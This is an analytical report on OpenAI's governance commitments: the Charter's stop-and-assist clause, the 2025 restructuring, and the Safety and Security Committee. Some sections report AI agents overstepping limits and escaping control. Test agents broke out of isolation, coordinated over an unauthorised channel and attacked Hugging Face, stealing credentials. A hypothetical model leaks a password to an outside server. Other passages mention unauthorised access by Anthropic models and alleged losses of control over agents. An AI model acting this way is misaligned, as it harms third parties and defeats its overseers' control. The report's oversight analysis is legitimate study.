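| Broadly distributed benefits | Use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all; avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power" | Aspiration, with no test for "unduly" |
| | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | A claim about law |
| | Raise substantial resources, but always act to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders | Partly checkable |
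| Long-term safety | Do the research that makes AGI safe, and spread it across the field | Aspiration, with no amount or deadline |
| | Late AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions | A concern |
| | Stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful project that comes close to AGI first | Checkable promise, on conditions that OpenAI judges |
| | Settle specifics case by case, with an example of a trigger | An illustration |
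| Technical leadership | OpenAI must be at the cutting edge, because advocacy alone would not be enough | A statement of strategy |
| | Strive to lead in areas that fit the mission | Aspiration |
| Cooperative orientation | Cooperate with other institutions and seek a global community | Aspiration that almost any partnership would satisfy |
| | Provide public goods that help society on the path to AGI | Aspiration |
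| | Publish most research "today", and expect to publish less later | Checkable in 2018, then a forecast |

The stop-and-assist clause is the only full operational pledge. The sentence on publishing includes a rough quantity, "most", but OpenAI also warned in it that it would probably publish less.

Outsiders can partly check the promise to "minimize" conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts six of the OpenAI Foundation's ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Altman, who has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. The count does not prove a breach, because minimizing conflicts allows some to remain, but a critic could fairly argue that OpenAI should have avoided more of these ties.

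### A fiduciary duty to humanity

A fiduciary duty obliges one party, such as a trustee, to act with care and put another's interests ahead of their own. If a trustee secretly profits from a deal, a court can undo the deal or make the trustee hand over the money. Read literally, OpenAI's sentence would mean that somebody could take the company to court for favouring its investors over humanity.

OpenAI could not create a fiduciary duty to humanity by publishing the Charter, because Delaware law and the company's certificate of incorporation determine whom its directors must serve. The word "our" also leaves unclear who owes the duty. The law places fiduciary duties on directors and officers, and a company does not ordinarily owe one to the public at large. A duty that OpenAI could end by editing a web page would give its beneficiaries little protection. The certificate did not mention humanity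 until two years after OpenAI published the Charter.

The Charter's statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" is now close to true for the nonprofit's directors. OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General that these directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries, in accordance with Delaware law. Not for Private Gain relied on a similar duty, and on the charitable purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, to argue that the nonprofit could not give up control of the business. The statement is less accurate for the directors of OpenAI Group, because in most of their decisions they balance humanity's benefit with other interests and none is primary.

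A contract can give a policy document some legal force among the contract's signatories. OpenAI's agreement for Aestas did this for the Charter's principles.

### The stop-and-assist clause, term by term

OpenAI explained the clause as a response to the danger of a race. If two laboratories are close to AGI and each fears that the other will finish first, both have a reason to skip safety tests. If one drops out and helps the other, the leader has less reason to hurry and more people and computers to work with. The reasoning is sound, but almost every term that decides when the clause applies is open to interpretation.

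OpenAI did not specify whose values count in "value-aligned." The term could mean sharing the aim of benefiting everyone, or agreeing with OpenAI on more contested matters, such as which governments should have access to AGI. A state laboratory with excellent engineers might fail this condition because OpenAI feared what the state would do with AGI.

**"Safety-conscious"** describes an attitude in ordinary English. OpenAI could look for evidence of it in published test results, delayed releases or access for outside evaluators, but the clause sets no minimum.

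OpenAI's example of a rival that "comes close" to building AGI is one with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI wrote only that a typical trigger "might be" this, so a rival could meet the condition without triggering the clause. OpenAI also didn't specify who would make the forecast. Because the Charter defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work, the forecaster would need to measure a large part of the economy.

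The words "before we do" limit the Charter's stop-and-assist clause to a rival that is ahead of OpenAI. While OpenAI believes it is in the lead, the clause requires nothing of it, and the section on technical leadership commits it to staying at the front.

The promised action is just as vague. "Stop competing" could mean cancelling one training run or closing ChatGPT, and "start assisting" could mean sharing research or handing over staff and data centres. OpenAI left the details to agreements that the rival would have to accept. Two leading companies that agreed not to compete would also need to consider antitrust law.

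### Applying the clause to Anthropic in 2026

Suppose that in September 2026 OpenAI's directors had asked whether Anthropic met the conditions. Anthropic has a good claim to similar values. Its certificate commits it to developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI in 2020 over differences about safety. A sceptical director could answer that Anthropic also has investors to satisfy and products to sell.

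On safety, the directors could have cited Altman himself. When Amodei called for the industry to slow down that month, Altman replied "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On the other hand, Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. But Not For Private Gain considers a similar incident at OpenAI arguably more serious, so a standard strict enough to exclude Anthropic would probably exclude OpenAI too.

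The forecast is harder to judge. The Indian Express reported that investors increasingly believed Anthropic led commercially, but a high valuation is poor evidence that a company is near AGI. If OpenAI's forecasters gave OpenAI and Anthropic each a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, Anthropic would meet OpenAI's example of a better-than-even chance. But the clause also requires Anthropic to get there first. If the two chances are independent, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that neither company succeeds and an 84% chance that at least one does. If the companies are also equally fast, each comes first in half of those cases, so Anthropic's chance of winning within two years is 42%, which is worse than even. OpenAI could therefore use the same forecast to justify either stopping or continuing to compete.

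OpenAI could also declare that it has already built AGI. When the company launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." If he was right, no rival could build AGI before OpenAI, and the clause could never apply. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* objects that the launch materials did not show how Astra met the Charter's definition. They left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations, which is closer to that definition than the mathematics and puzzle scores OpenAI published. It therefore still seems undecided who will be first to build AGI as the Charter defines it.

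OpenAI alone would judge Anthropic's values and safety record, make the forecast, and decide what counts as AGI and which company is ahead. Only the terms of the assistance would need someone else's agreement. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, describes a race-like dynamic between the two companies, which is the situation OpenAI wrote the clause to avoid. OpenAI could make the promise much easier to check, without rewording it, by publishing its criteria and naming an independent panel to make the forecast.

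### Altman's five principles

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission sentence and lists five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It is more than twice as long as the Charter, and most of it concerns matters that OpenAI barely mentioned in 2018.

Under the principle of democratisation, Altman promises that OpenAI will work against AI's tendency to concentrate power. The Charter had already committed the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. Altman goes further by warning that a handful of AI companies could control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he wants democratic processes to shape the key decisions. But he does not identify a decision that OpenAI would hand over, or a body that would make it. His main remedy is to give as many people as possible access to AI,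 which is also OpenAI's business. OpenAI's follow-up, *built for broad benefit*, extends the warning to power held by a few governments or individuals.

Empowerment means giving users wide freedom while minimising harm, which for Altman includes catastrophic harm, local harm and corrosive effects on society. He promises to err on the side of caution until evidence supports relaxing a constraint. The Charter has no equivalent principle and does not mention users or products. Under universal prosperity, Altman argues that the world needs huge amounts of AI infrastructure and that governments may need new economic models. He uses this principle, which sets no limit on spending, to explain why OpenAI buys so much computing power while its revenue is relatively small.

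The principle of resilience adds the most on safety. Altman argues that no laboratory can secure a good future alone, because a capable model might help someone create a new pathogen, and society would then need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. As models get better at hacking, he wants defenders to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He proposes these measures in addition to making OpenAI's own systems safe. He also promises "significant use" of the Foundation's resources. There is some evidence of this, as Not For Private Gain reports that the Foundation has made AI resilience a grant area and put OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in charge of it.

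The closest equivalent to the stop-and-assist clause is also under resilience. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the clause in that it could apply when OpenAI is ahead. But Altman is predicting collaboration, and he neither specifies what would trigger it nor promises that OpenAI would stop competing.

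The Adaptability principle allows OpenAI to change its positions, and Altman gives the example of giving up some empowerment for more resilience. It also promises that OpenAI will be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", which is the easiest promise in the text to check.

Altman leaves out the fiduciary duty to humanity, the promise to minimise conflicts of interest and the definition of AGI. He also leaves out the commitment to share research and the statement that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others to succeed. That last omission matters for the stop-and-assist clause, because a company that can fulfil its mission through someone else's success has a reason to stop competing.

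### Did the new principles replace the Charter?

Several writers compared the documents by counting words. caput, in *Their principles*, found 12 mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in what it called the new version, and concluded that OpenAI had downgraded AGI to a footnote. The count is correct, but it is weak evidence for that conclusion, because one of the two mentions is in the mission sentence and Altman also writes about "superintelligence" and "truly general AI". The Charter promises that are missing from the 2026 principles are better evidence of a change.

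In the 2026 principles, Altman neither mentioned the 2018 Charter nor withdrew anything in it. He also did not write that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Desmarais reported that change in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, which treated the new text as an update of the Charter. OpenAI still had the complete Charter on its website in August 2026, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September with the stop-and-assist clause intact. OpenAI had also cited the Charter as its source for the definition of AGI when it wrote to California's attorney general in May 2025.

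Desmarais may still be right about how OpenAI now thinks. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) describes its work as guided by Altman's five principles. In the Charter, it still says it uses the 2018 principles to carry out its mission. It has not explained which text prevails where they differ. If OpenAI has abandoned the clause, Altman's promise of transparency would seem to require an explanation. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it is still committed to the clause and to describe how it is preparing to carry it out.

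### "Publish" in California, "using" in Delaware

Before October 2025, OpenAI could have taken the Charter down at any time. Under paragraph 4 of its memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". When the Delaware Department of Justice announced its own review, it worded the condition differently, saying that OpenAI Group's commitment to the mission includes "using the principles" in the Charter to carry it out.

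If the agreement only requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, OpenAI can comply by keeping it online, and it could go on competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI. If the agreement requires OpenAI to use the principles, ignoring the stop-and-assist clause could be a breach, and an attorney general could demand to know how OpenAI had judged the rival.

Lawyers could dispute what California's sentence requires. The state could argue that the memorandum's terms are representations on which the attorney general relied, and that OpenAI represented that it "will use" these principles. OpenAI could reply that it promised only to publish them, and that the memorandum excludes any understanding outside its own text, including Delaware's. OpenAI's reading fits the grammar better, but the company might struggle to persuade a judge that it was free to ignore principles it had told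 a regulator it would use.

The difference between the states may also be smaller than it looks. Delaware's wording comes from a press announcement summarising the attorney general's formal statement. Not For Private Gain writes in the body of its September report that the agreements require OpenAI Group to "adopt" the Charter. But in the compliance table, it describes the commitment to both states as publishing the Charter, and it rates OpenAI compliant because the page is still online.

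California's memorandum also leaves room for OpenAI to edit the Charter. It lists six actions for which OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written approval and four that require advance notice to the attorney general, and amending the Charter is on neither list. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published at" a web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever OpenAI puts on that page later. Under the second reading, OpenAI could delete the stop-and-assist clause and publish the rest.

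The clause may get more support from a separate rule that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Giving way to a rival to prevent a dangerous race is arguably such an issue. If so, the directors could refuse to give way because they believed OpenAI would handle AGI more safely, but not because stopping would ruin the stockholders.

### The statement of 30 November 2026

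In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman returned to the danger of a race and proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise over time. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

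Altman and Brockman suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each correct next word or word fragment. A model that always gave the correct one a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. The result depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into fragments, so laboratories would have to agree on both to compare scores. Altman and Brockman did not propose a number. For the first threshold, they wanted the criteria to focus on whether developers can monitor a model's behaviour, which they said had become harder as models grew more capable.

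The statement contains one modest operational pledge, that OpenAI will publish its perplexity progress over time. OpenAI set no schedule, but an outsider could notice if it never did so. Most strikingly, the statement expresses a preference to "never build superintelligence" rather than surrender humanity's control over its future. It calls this a commitment, but does not define superintelligence or describe what would count as surrendering control. It also does not promise that OpenAI will stop at a threshold if other companies refuse to. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

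OpenAI's recent conduct is stronger evidence than the statement. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published two weeks before the statement, named four outside organisations that would independently evaluate the company's models for alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Outsiders can check whether those assessments take place and whether the results are published.

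In the stop-and-assist clause of 2018, OpenAI proposed to end a dangerous race by leaving it and helping the leader. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman instead wrote that many companies, rather than one, should succeed, and that common standards should keep cautious companies from losing ground. This plan would not require OpenAI to entrust AGI to a competitor. But it depends on rivals accepting the same limits, whereas OpenAI could stop competing without their agreement.

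## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the mission as a duty of directors

The duty OpenAI's directors owe to the mission is harder to change than a set of principles, which the company can replace whenever it likes. Since 28 October 2025, the directors of OpenAI Group have had to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety or security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on this rule before they let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Under the old structure, the mission outranked profit in every decision. It now does so only in safety and security decisions, and neither the company nor the two states have published a full definition of which decisions those are.

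### How the mission bound the business from 2019

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it tied the company to the nonprofit by contract and ownership. The subsidiary's operating agreement, like the Aestas agreement of 2023, put the mission and the Charter above profit, and every investor and employee had to accept it. The nonprofit also wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, a management company that had the power to run the subsidiary.

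Not For Private Gain (2025) explained to the two attorneys general why it mattered that the nonprofit's directors both controlled the business and owed their duty to a charitable purpose. Because the attorneys general supervise charities, they could hold those directors to that purpose in anything the business did.

The nonprofit also owned any profit above the caps on investors' and employees' returns. Under the early cap of 100 times their investment, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and its licence to Microsoft, its largest backer, excluded AGI technology.

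The nonprofit had complete legal control, but there were limits to it in practice. In November 2023 its board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director. Almost every employee then supported him, as OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) recounts, and he returned.

### The December 2024 plan and the reversal in May

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own staff and support charitable work in health care, education and science. It would have owned stock in the business but, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), would have had no more power than any other minority stockholder.

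OpenAI defended the change mainly by pointing to the cost of AI. In its letter to California's attorney general, it wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in 2018. Many investors had declined to invest because the old structure did not offer ordinary shares. OpenAI argued that if it could not raise as much money as its rivals, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead.

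On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed the most contested part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would control the PBC. OpenAI attributed the decision to its board's deliberation and to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice mentions "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

Not For Private Gain replied a week later that voting control would not be enough. A PBC director appointed by a charity has the same duty to balance interests as one appointed by an investment fund. If the nonprofit fired a director for favouring profit, the replacement would have the same duty, face the same facts, and might have to make the same choice. The group also quoted Delaware's Supreme Court, which described stockholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form". Stockholders elect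 directors and vote on a few large transactions, but they do not run the company. An attorney general supervising the nonprofit can only make it use the powers it has, so if the nonprofit lost power over the business, the attorney general would too.

The group therefore asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate that would make the mission and the Charter the directors' primary duty. To make the clause enforceable, the group wanted either stronger powers for the nonprofit or another independent enforcer.

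OpenAI's letter, dated three days later, answered a different coalition's petition but addressed many of the same objections. OpenAI stressed that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time and would have to consent to any change of mission. It denied that it was converting a charity into a business, and compared the arrangement to the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.

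These points reasonably answer the charge that the nonprofit would give up control, but they do not answer the objection about directors' duties. OpenAI wrote that in the old structure profit was "always subordinated to the social mission", and two pages later that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against two other interests. OpenAI presented this as continuity, but Not For Private Gain opposed this very change.

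The final agreement gave directors the primary duty to the mission that critics had wanted, but only for safety and security. The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the original plan and the outcome.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
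| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints directors, can remove them, and approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's stock | Reportedly about 2% | Reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion |
| Nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps | All of them | None | None, but it may receive more stock if the share price rises tenfold |
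| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |

### The mission clauses of the memorandum

Paragraph 3 of the memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025) requires OpenAI Group to have the same mission as the nonprofit, so OpenAI could not use the restructuring to give its business a weaker purpose. The paragraph also keeps the nonprofit's mission as stated in its certificate at the time of the restructuring. It does not expressly forbid a later amendment, but if the nonprofit changed its mission, OpenAI Group would have to make the same change for the two missions to match.

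Paragraph 7 lets the nonprofit veto changes to OpenAI Group's mission. OpenAI Group also needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell the company or to create new stock that can vote for directors. These protections depend on special stock, called Class N, which carries the right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and which only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up.

Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general of a change of mission, a change of control, or any amendment that would end the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors. This requirement does not clearly apply to repealing the rule that only the mission counts on safety issues, because repeal would not change the mission's wording. The attorney general could still object that paragraph 8 requires the certificate to include the rule.

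Paragraph 8, the most important for the directors' duty, describes a clause in OpenAI Group's certificate about "safety and security issues" that concern OpenAI's operations. When the board decides such an issue, the clause requires it to consider only the mission and to disregard everything else, including stockholders' financial interests. On all other issues, the directors balance interests as the directors of any PBC do. For example, they can consider investors' returns when they set the price of a ChatGPT subscription, but not when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

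Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. If the rule is read narrowly, OpenAI Group's directors could consider the cost to stockholders when they decide whether to oppose a law on AI safety.

Under the memorandum, the rule applies to every action and decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) take in that role. Its scope is otherwise unclear, because the SSC's powers come partly from an unpublished resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024, and OpenAI has not explained publicly how it interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain asked in September 2026, for example, whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

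Enforcement is less direct than the strict wording suggests. Paragraph 8 records that the certificate contains the rule, so OpenAI arguably complies with the memorandum as long as the clause is there. A director who secretly weighed profit in a safety decision would violate the certificate, and OpenAI Group's stockholders, including the nonprofit, could complain. An attorney general could also act against the nonprofit's directors if they appointed, or failed to remove, people who ignored the mission. In either case, someone would have to prove what the directors had considered.

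### The Safety and Security Committee's powers

Paragraphs 9 to 11 of the memorandum make the SSC, a committee of the nonprofit's board, responsible for overseeing safety. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, so its oversight starts before a release. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The attorney general must receive a copy of that contract, but the public has no right to one.

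The SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power is significant because OpenAI sets those thresholds itself in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The SSC's judgement matters most where the framework has gaps. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025 when it classified GPT-6 Astra as having critical cyber capabilities. The framework did not specify safeguards for models at that level, although OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached it.

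The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on OpenAI Group's. The chair may attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get, plus any additional information they get about safety. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has held the post since before the restructuring. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no notice period.

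### A launch date that could fall on either side

Suppose OpenAI Group plans to release a new model on 2 March. The model has passed every test in the Preparedness Framework. In the last week of testing, engineers find that the model copied a password to an outside server in 3 of 500 long runs. They don't know why and want three weeks to find out. The sales team expects the delay to cost $300 million, because a large customer will probably sign with a rival that launches on 9 March.

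Management could present this to OpenAI Group's board as a scheduling question and propose keeping the launch date while limiting the length of runs until the engineers finish. If the date is an ordinary business decision, the directors may weigh the $300 million against the risk to users and the mission. They could vote to launch, and the safe harbour for PBC directors would probably protect them.

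The head of safety could instead take the three runs to the SSC. Neither the committee's members nor OpenAI Group's directors are allowed to take the $300 million into account when they consider the issue. The SSC could hold back the model for three weeks even though it passed every test.

The facts are the same in both versions, so the law should probably treat them the same way. Paragraph 8 refers to safety "issues", not to board agenda items labelled as safety, and an unexplained leak of passwords is surely a safety issue. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that almost every release raises some safety question, so this reading would leave little room for balancing in product decisions. That may be true, but the two attorneys general may well have wanted that result for releases. Until OpenAI publishes its interpretation or a court rules, the people who prepare the board's papers will have a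 lot of influence over which duty applies.

Even if everyone agreed that only the mission counted, the directors could still vote to launch on 2 March. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI argued that it must attract capital and keep up with rivals to make AGI beneficial. A director could argue that losing a large customer to a less careful company would be bad for humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have also argued that wide access to AI is a form of protection. The rule forbids the directors to count the stockholders' $300 million, but it does not clearly forbid these arguments, which also favor launching.

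The rule would still make some difference. A board paper citing lost sales as a reason to launch would be evidence of a breach, and directors who could not mention sales would have to defend the decision on other grounds. For this reason, Not For Private Gain proposed that the attorneys general require the SSC to record its reasons at the time of each important decision. Without such records, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the directors had followed the rule.

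### Kolter's testimony and the committee's independence

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or data before its final review, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority.

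In the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. It is also unclear whether both requests came after October 2025, since the SSC could already halt releases before the restructuring. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's management respects the committee, or that the delays were short and cost little. Still, two formal requests are more evidence of a practical effect than exists for most mission statements. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favour money when it conflicts with their mission, whatever their legal structure. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against that, though a delay that cost OpenAI a lot of money would be much stronger evidence.

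Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, accepts that the SSC has used its powers but doubts that it can use them well. The group's September 2026 report relies on what OpenAI has made public. The SSC consists of part-time directors, and the group found no evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the business. The nonprofit had no chief executive and made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, who worked mainly on grants and general operations.

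At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He said that it did not, that OpenAI's PBC "does AI research and ensures safety", and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The group took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's oversight role. Taylor's description is hard to reconcile with a memorandum that puts the SSC in the nonprofit, though he may only have been answering a question about research.

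The lack of staff would be easy to fix. Paragraph 13 requires OpenAI Group to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement. If the SSC lacks staff, the nonprofit's directors either haven't asked for staff or have decided that the SSC doesn't need them.

Most of those directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be making a demand on themselves. They have different duties on each board, and paragraph 21 requires them to take annual training on keeping those duties separate. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. The memorandum also requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it lets that board judge whether a director's outside interests matter.

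The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour speed. It will receive additional OpenAI Group stock if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years of the restructuring. The business was worth about $500 billion then, so the target implies a value of about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releases. The incentive is weaker than an ordinary stock option because the money would go to a charity rather than to the directors, but directors could easily persuade themselves that a richer foundation is good for humanity.

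### The Hugging Face attack as a test of oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code.

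Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In May, a team noticed agents communicating on a message board. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI was not running its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning on these evaluations. It took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

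On this evidence, Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The evidence for that charge is rather weak, because the rule governs what directors may consider, while employees made the known mistakes during testing. Those employees may have wanted to save time or money, but they may also have misjudged the danger.

The attack is better evidence about the SSC. The committee's duty to oversee safety covers the development of models, so it did not have to wait for a planned release. But OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the message board in May or the crash in July. If nobody did, the committee lacked the information it needed to use its power. If the committee was told, it needs to explain why the tests continued. The two delays that Kolter described would not show which of these happened, because a committee can be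 strict about releases and still know little about testing.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated testing environments, stronger controls on agents and more money for intervening when models misbehave. It also said the SSC would oversee its investigation. Similar incidents have happened at Anthropic and Meta. In November, OpenAI published procedures for its new outside assessors, including rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publishing results. If the assessors report to the SSC, they could give it information that does not depend on OpenAI's management.

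In October 2025, California's attorney general said that the concessions he had secured would ensure "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). But on 16 November 2026 he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it responded to subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these claims.

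The state brought its claims under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than under the memorandum. This was probably easier, because proving a breach of the mission-only rule would require evidence of what directors had considered, while a nuisance claim can focus on the danger to the public. Unfair-competition law also provides for civil penalties, while the memorandum sets no fine. California could have brought similar claims against a company that had made no commitment to benefit humanity.

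### A second independent director

Under paragraph 14, OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one director besides the SSC's chair served only on the nonprofit's board. It had not done so by July 2026, when it appointed two executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers.

OpenAI met the requirement on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, when Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he attends OpenAI Group's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

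His appointment gives the SSC a member who has publicly criticised the industry's handling of risk. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour it can verify. In its complaint against OpenAI, California later quoted a warning that matches a sentence in his statement word for word, and attributed it to "current and former employees".

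The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site's review of the agreement's first year, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards, so the two who don't could easily lose a vote of the full board. They may have more influence on the SSC, where a decision to halt a release would start. The site also points to the $20 billion contract OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold stock in Cerebras, and one more independent director does little to address that kind of conflict of interest.

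### The first annual mission report

When Not For Private Gain completed its September review, OpenAI had not published the annual mission report that paragraph 17 requires. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI published one by 28 October 2026. There is therefore no confirmed first-year report showing how OpenAI Group measures its progress toward benefiting all of humanity.

OpenAI would not necessarily be in breach if it had not produced its first report by the first anniversary of the restructuring, because paragraph 17 sets no date for that report. Paragraph 14, by contrast, gives OpenAI "one year" from the restructuring to find its second independent director. OpenAI could argue that a report on a full year has to come after the year ends. That argument would be plausible for a few weeks or months but harder to accept as the second year went on.

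The memorandum also doesn't specify what a report must contain. OpenAI could fill one with figures on ChatGPT's users and the nonprofit's grants, and it would arguably comply. Not For Private Gain has asked for information that would reveal more about the directors' duty:

- what OpenAI counts as a safety or security decision;
- when the SSC required a safeguard or delayed a model, and why;
- when OpenAI told the SSC about the events that led to the Hugging Face attack;
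- how much money and how many staff the SSC has;
- how directors on both boards handle conflicts between their duties.

OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing trade secrets. The answer about the definition would be especially useful, because outsiders would then know which decisions the mission-only rule covers before the next dispute over one.

### What a stock market listing would change

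OpenAI confidentially filed for an initial public offering in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In August its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, which comes from its Class N stock. The mission-only rule would also stay in the certificate unless the nonprofit approved its removal.

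New investors could still gain some influence. OpenAI Group's stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although stockholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the nonprofit held 26% of the stock, removing a director it supported would have required the votes of about 90% of the remaining shares. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have reduced the nonprofit's stake to about 22%, which would lower the required share to 86%. If a listing and later share sales reduced the stake to 15%, the required share would be 78%.

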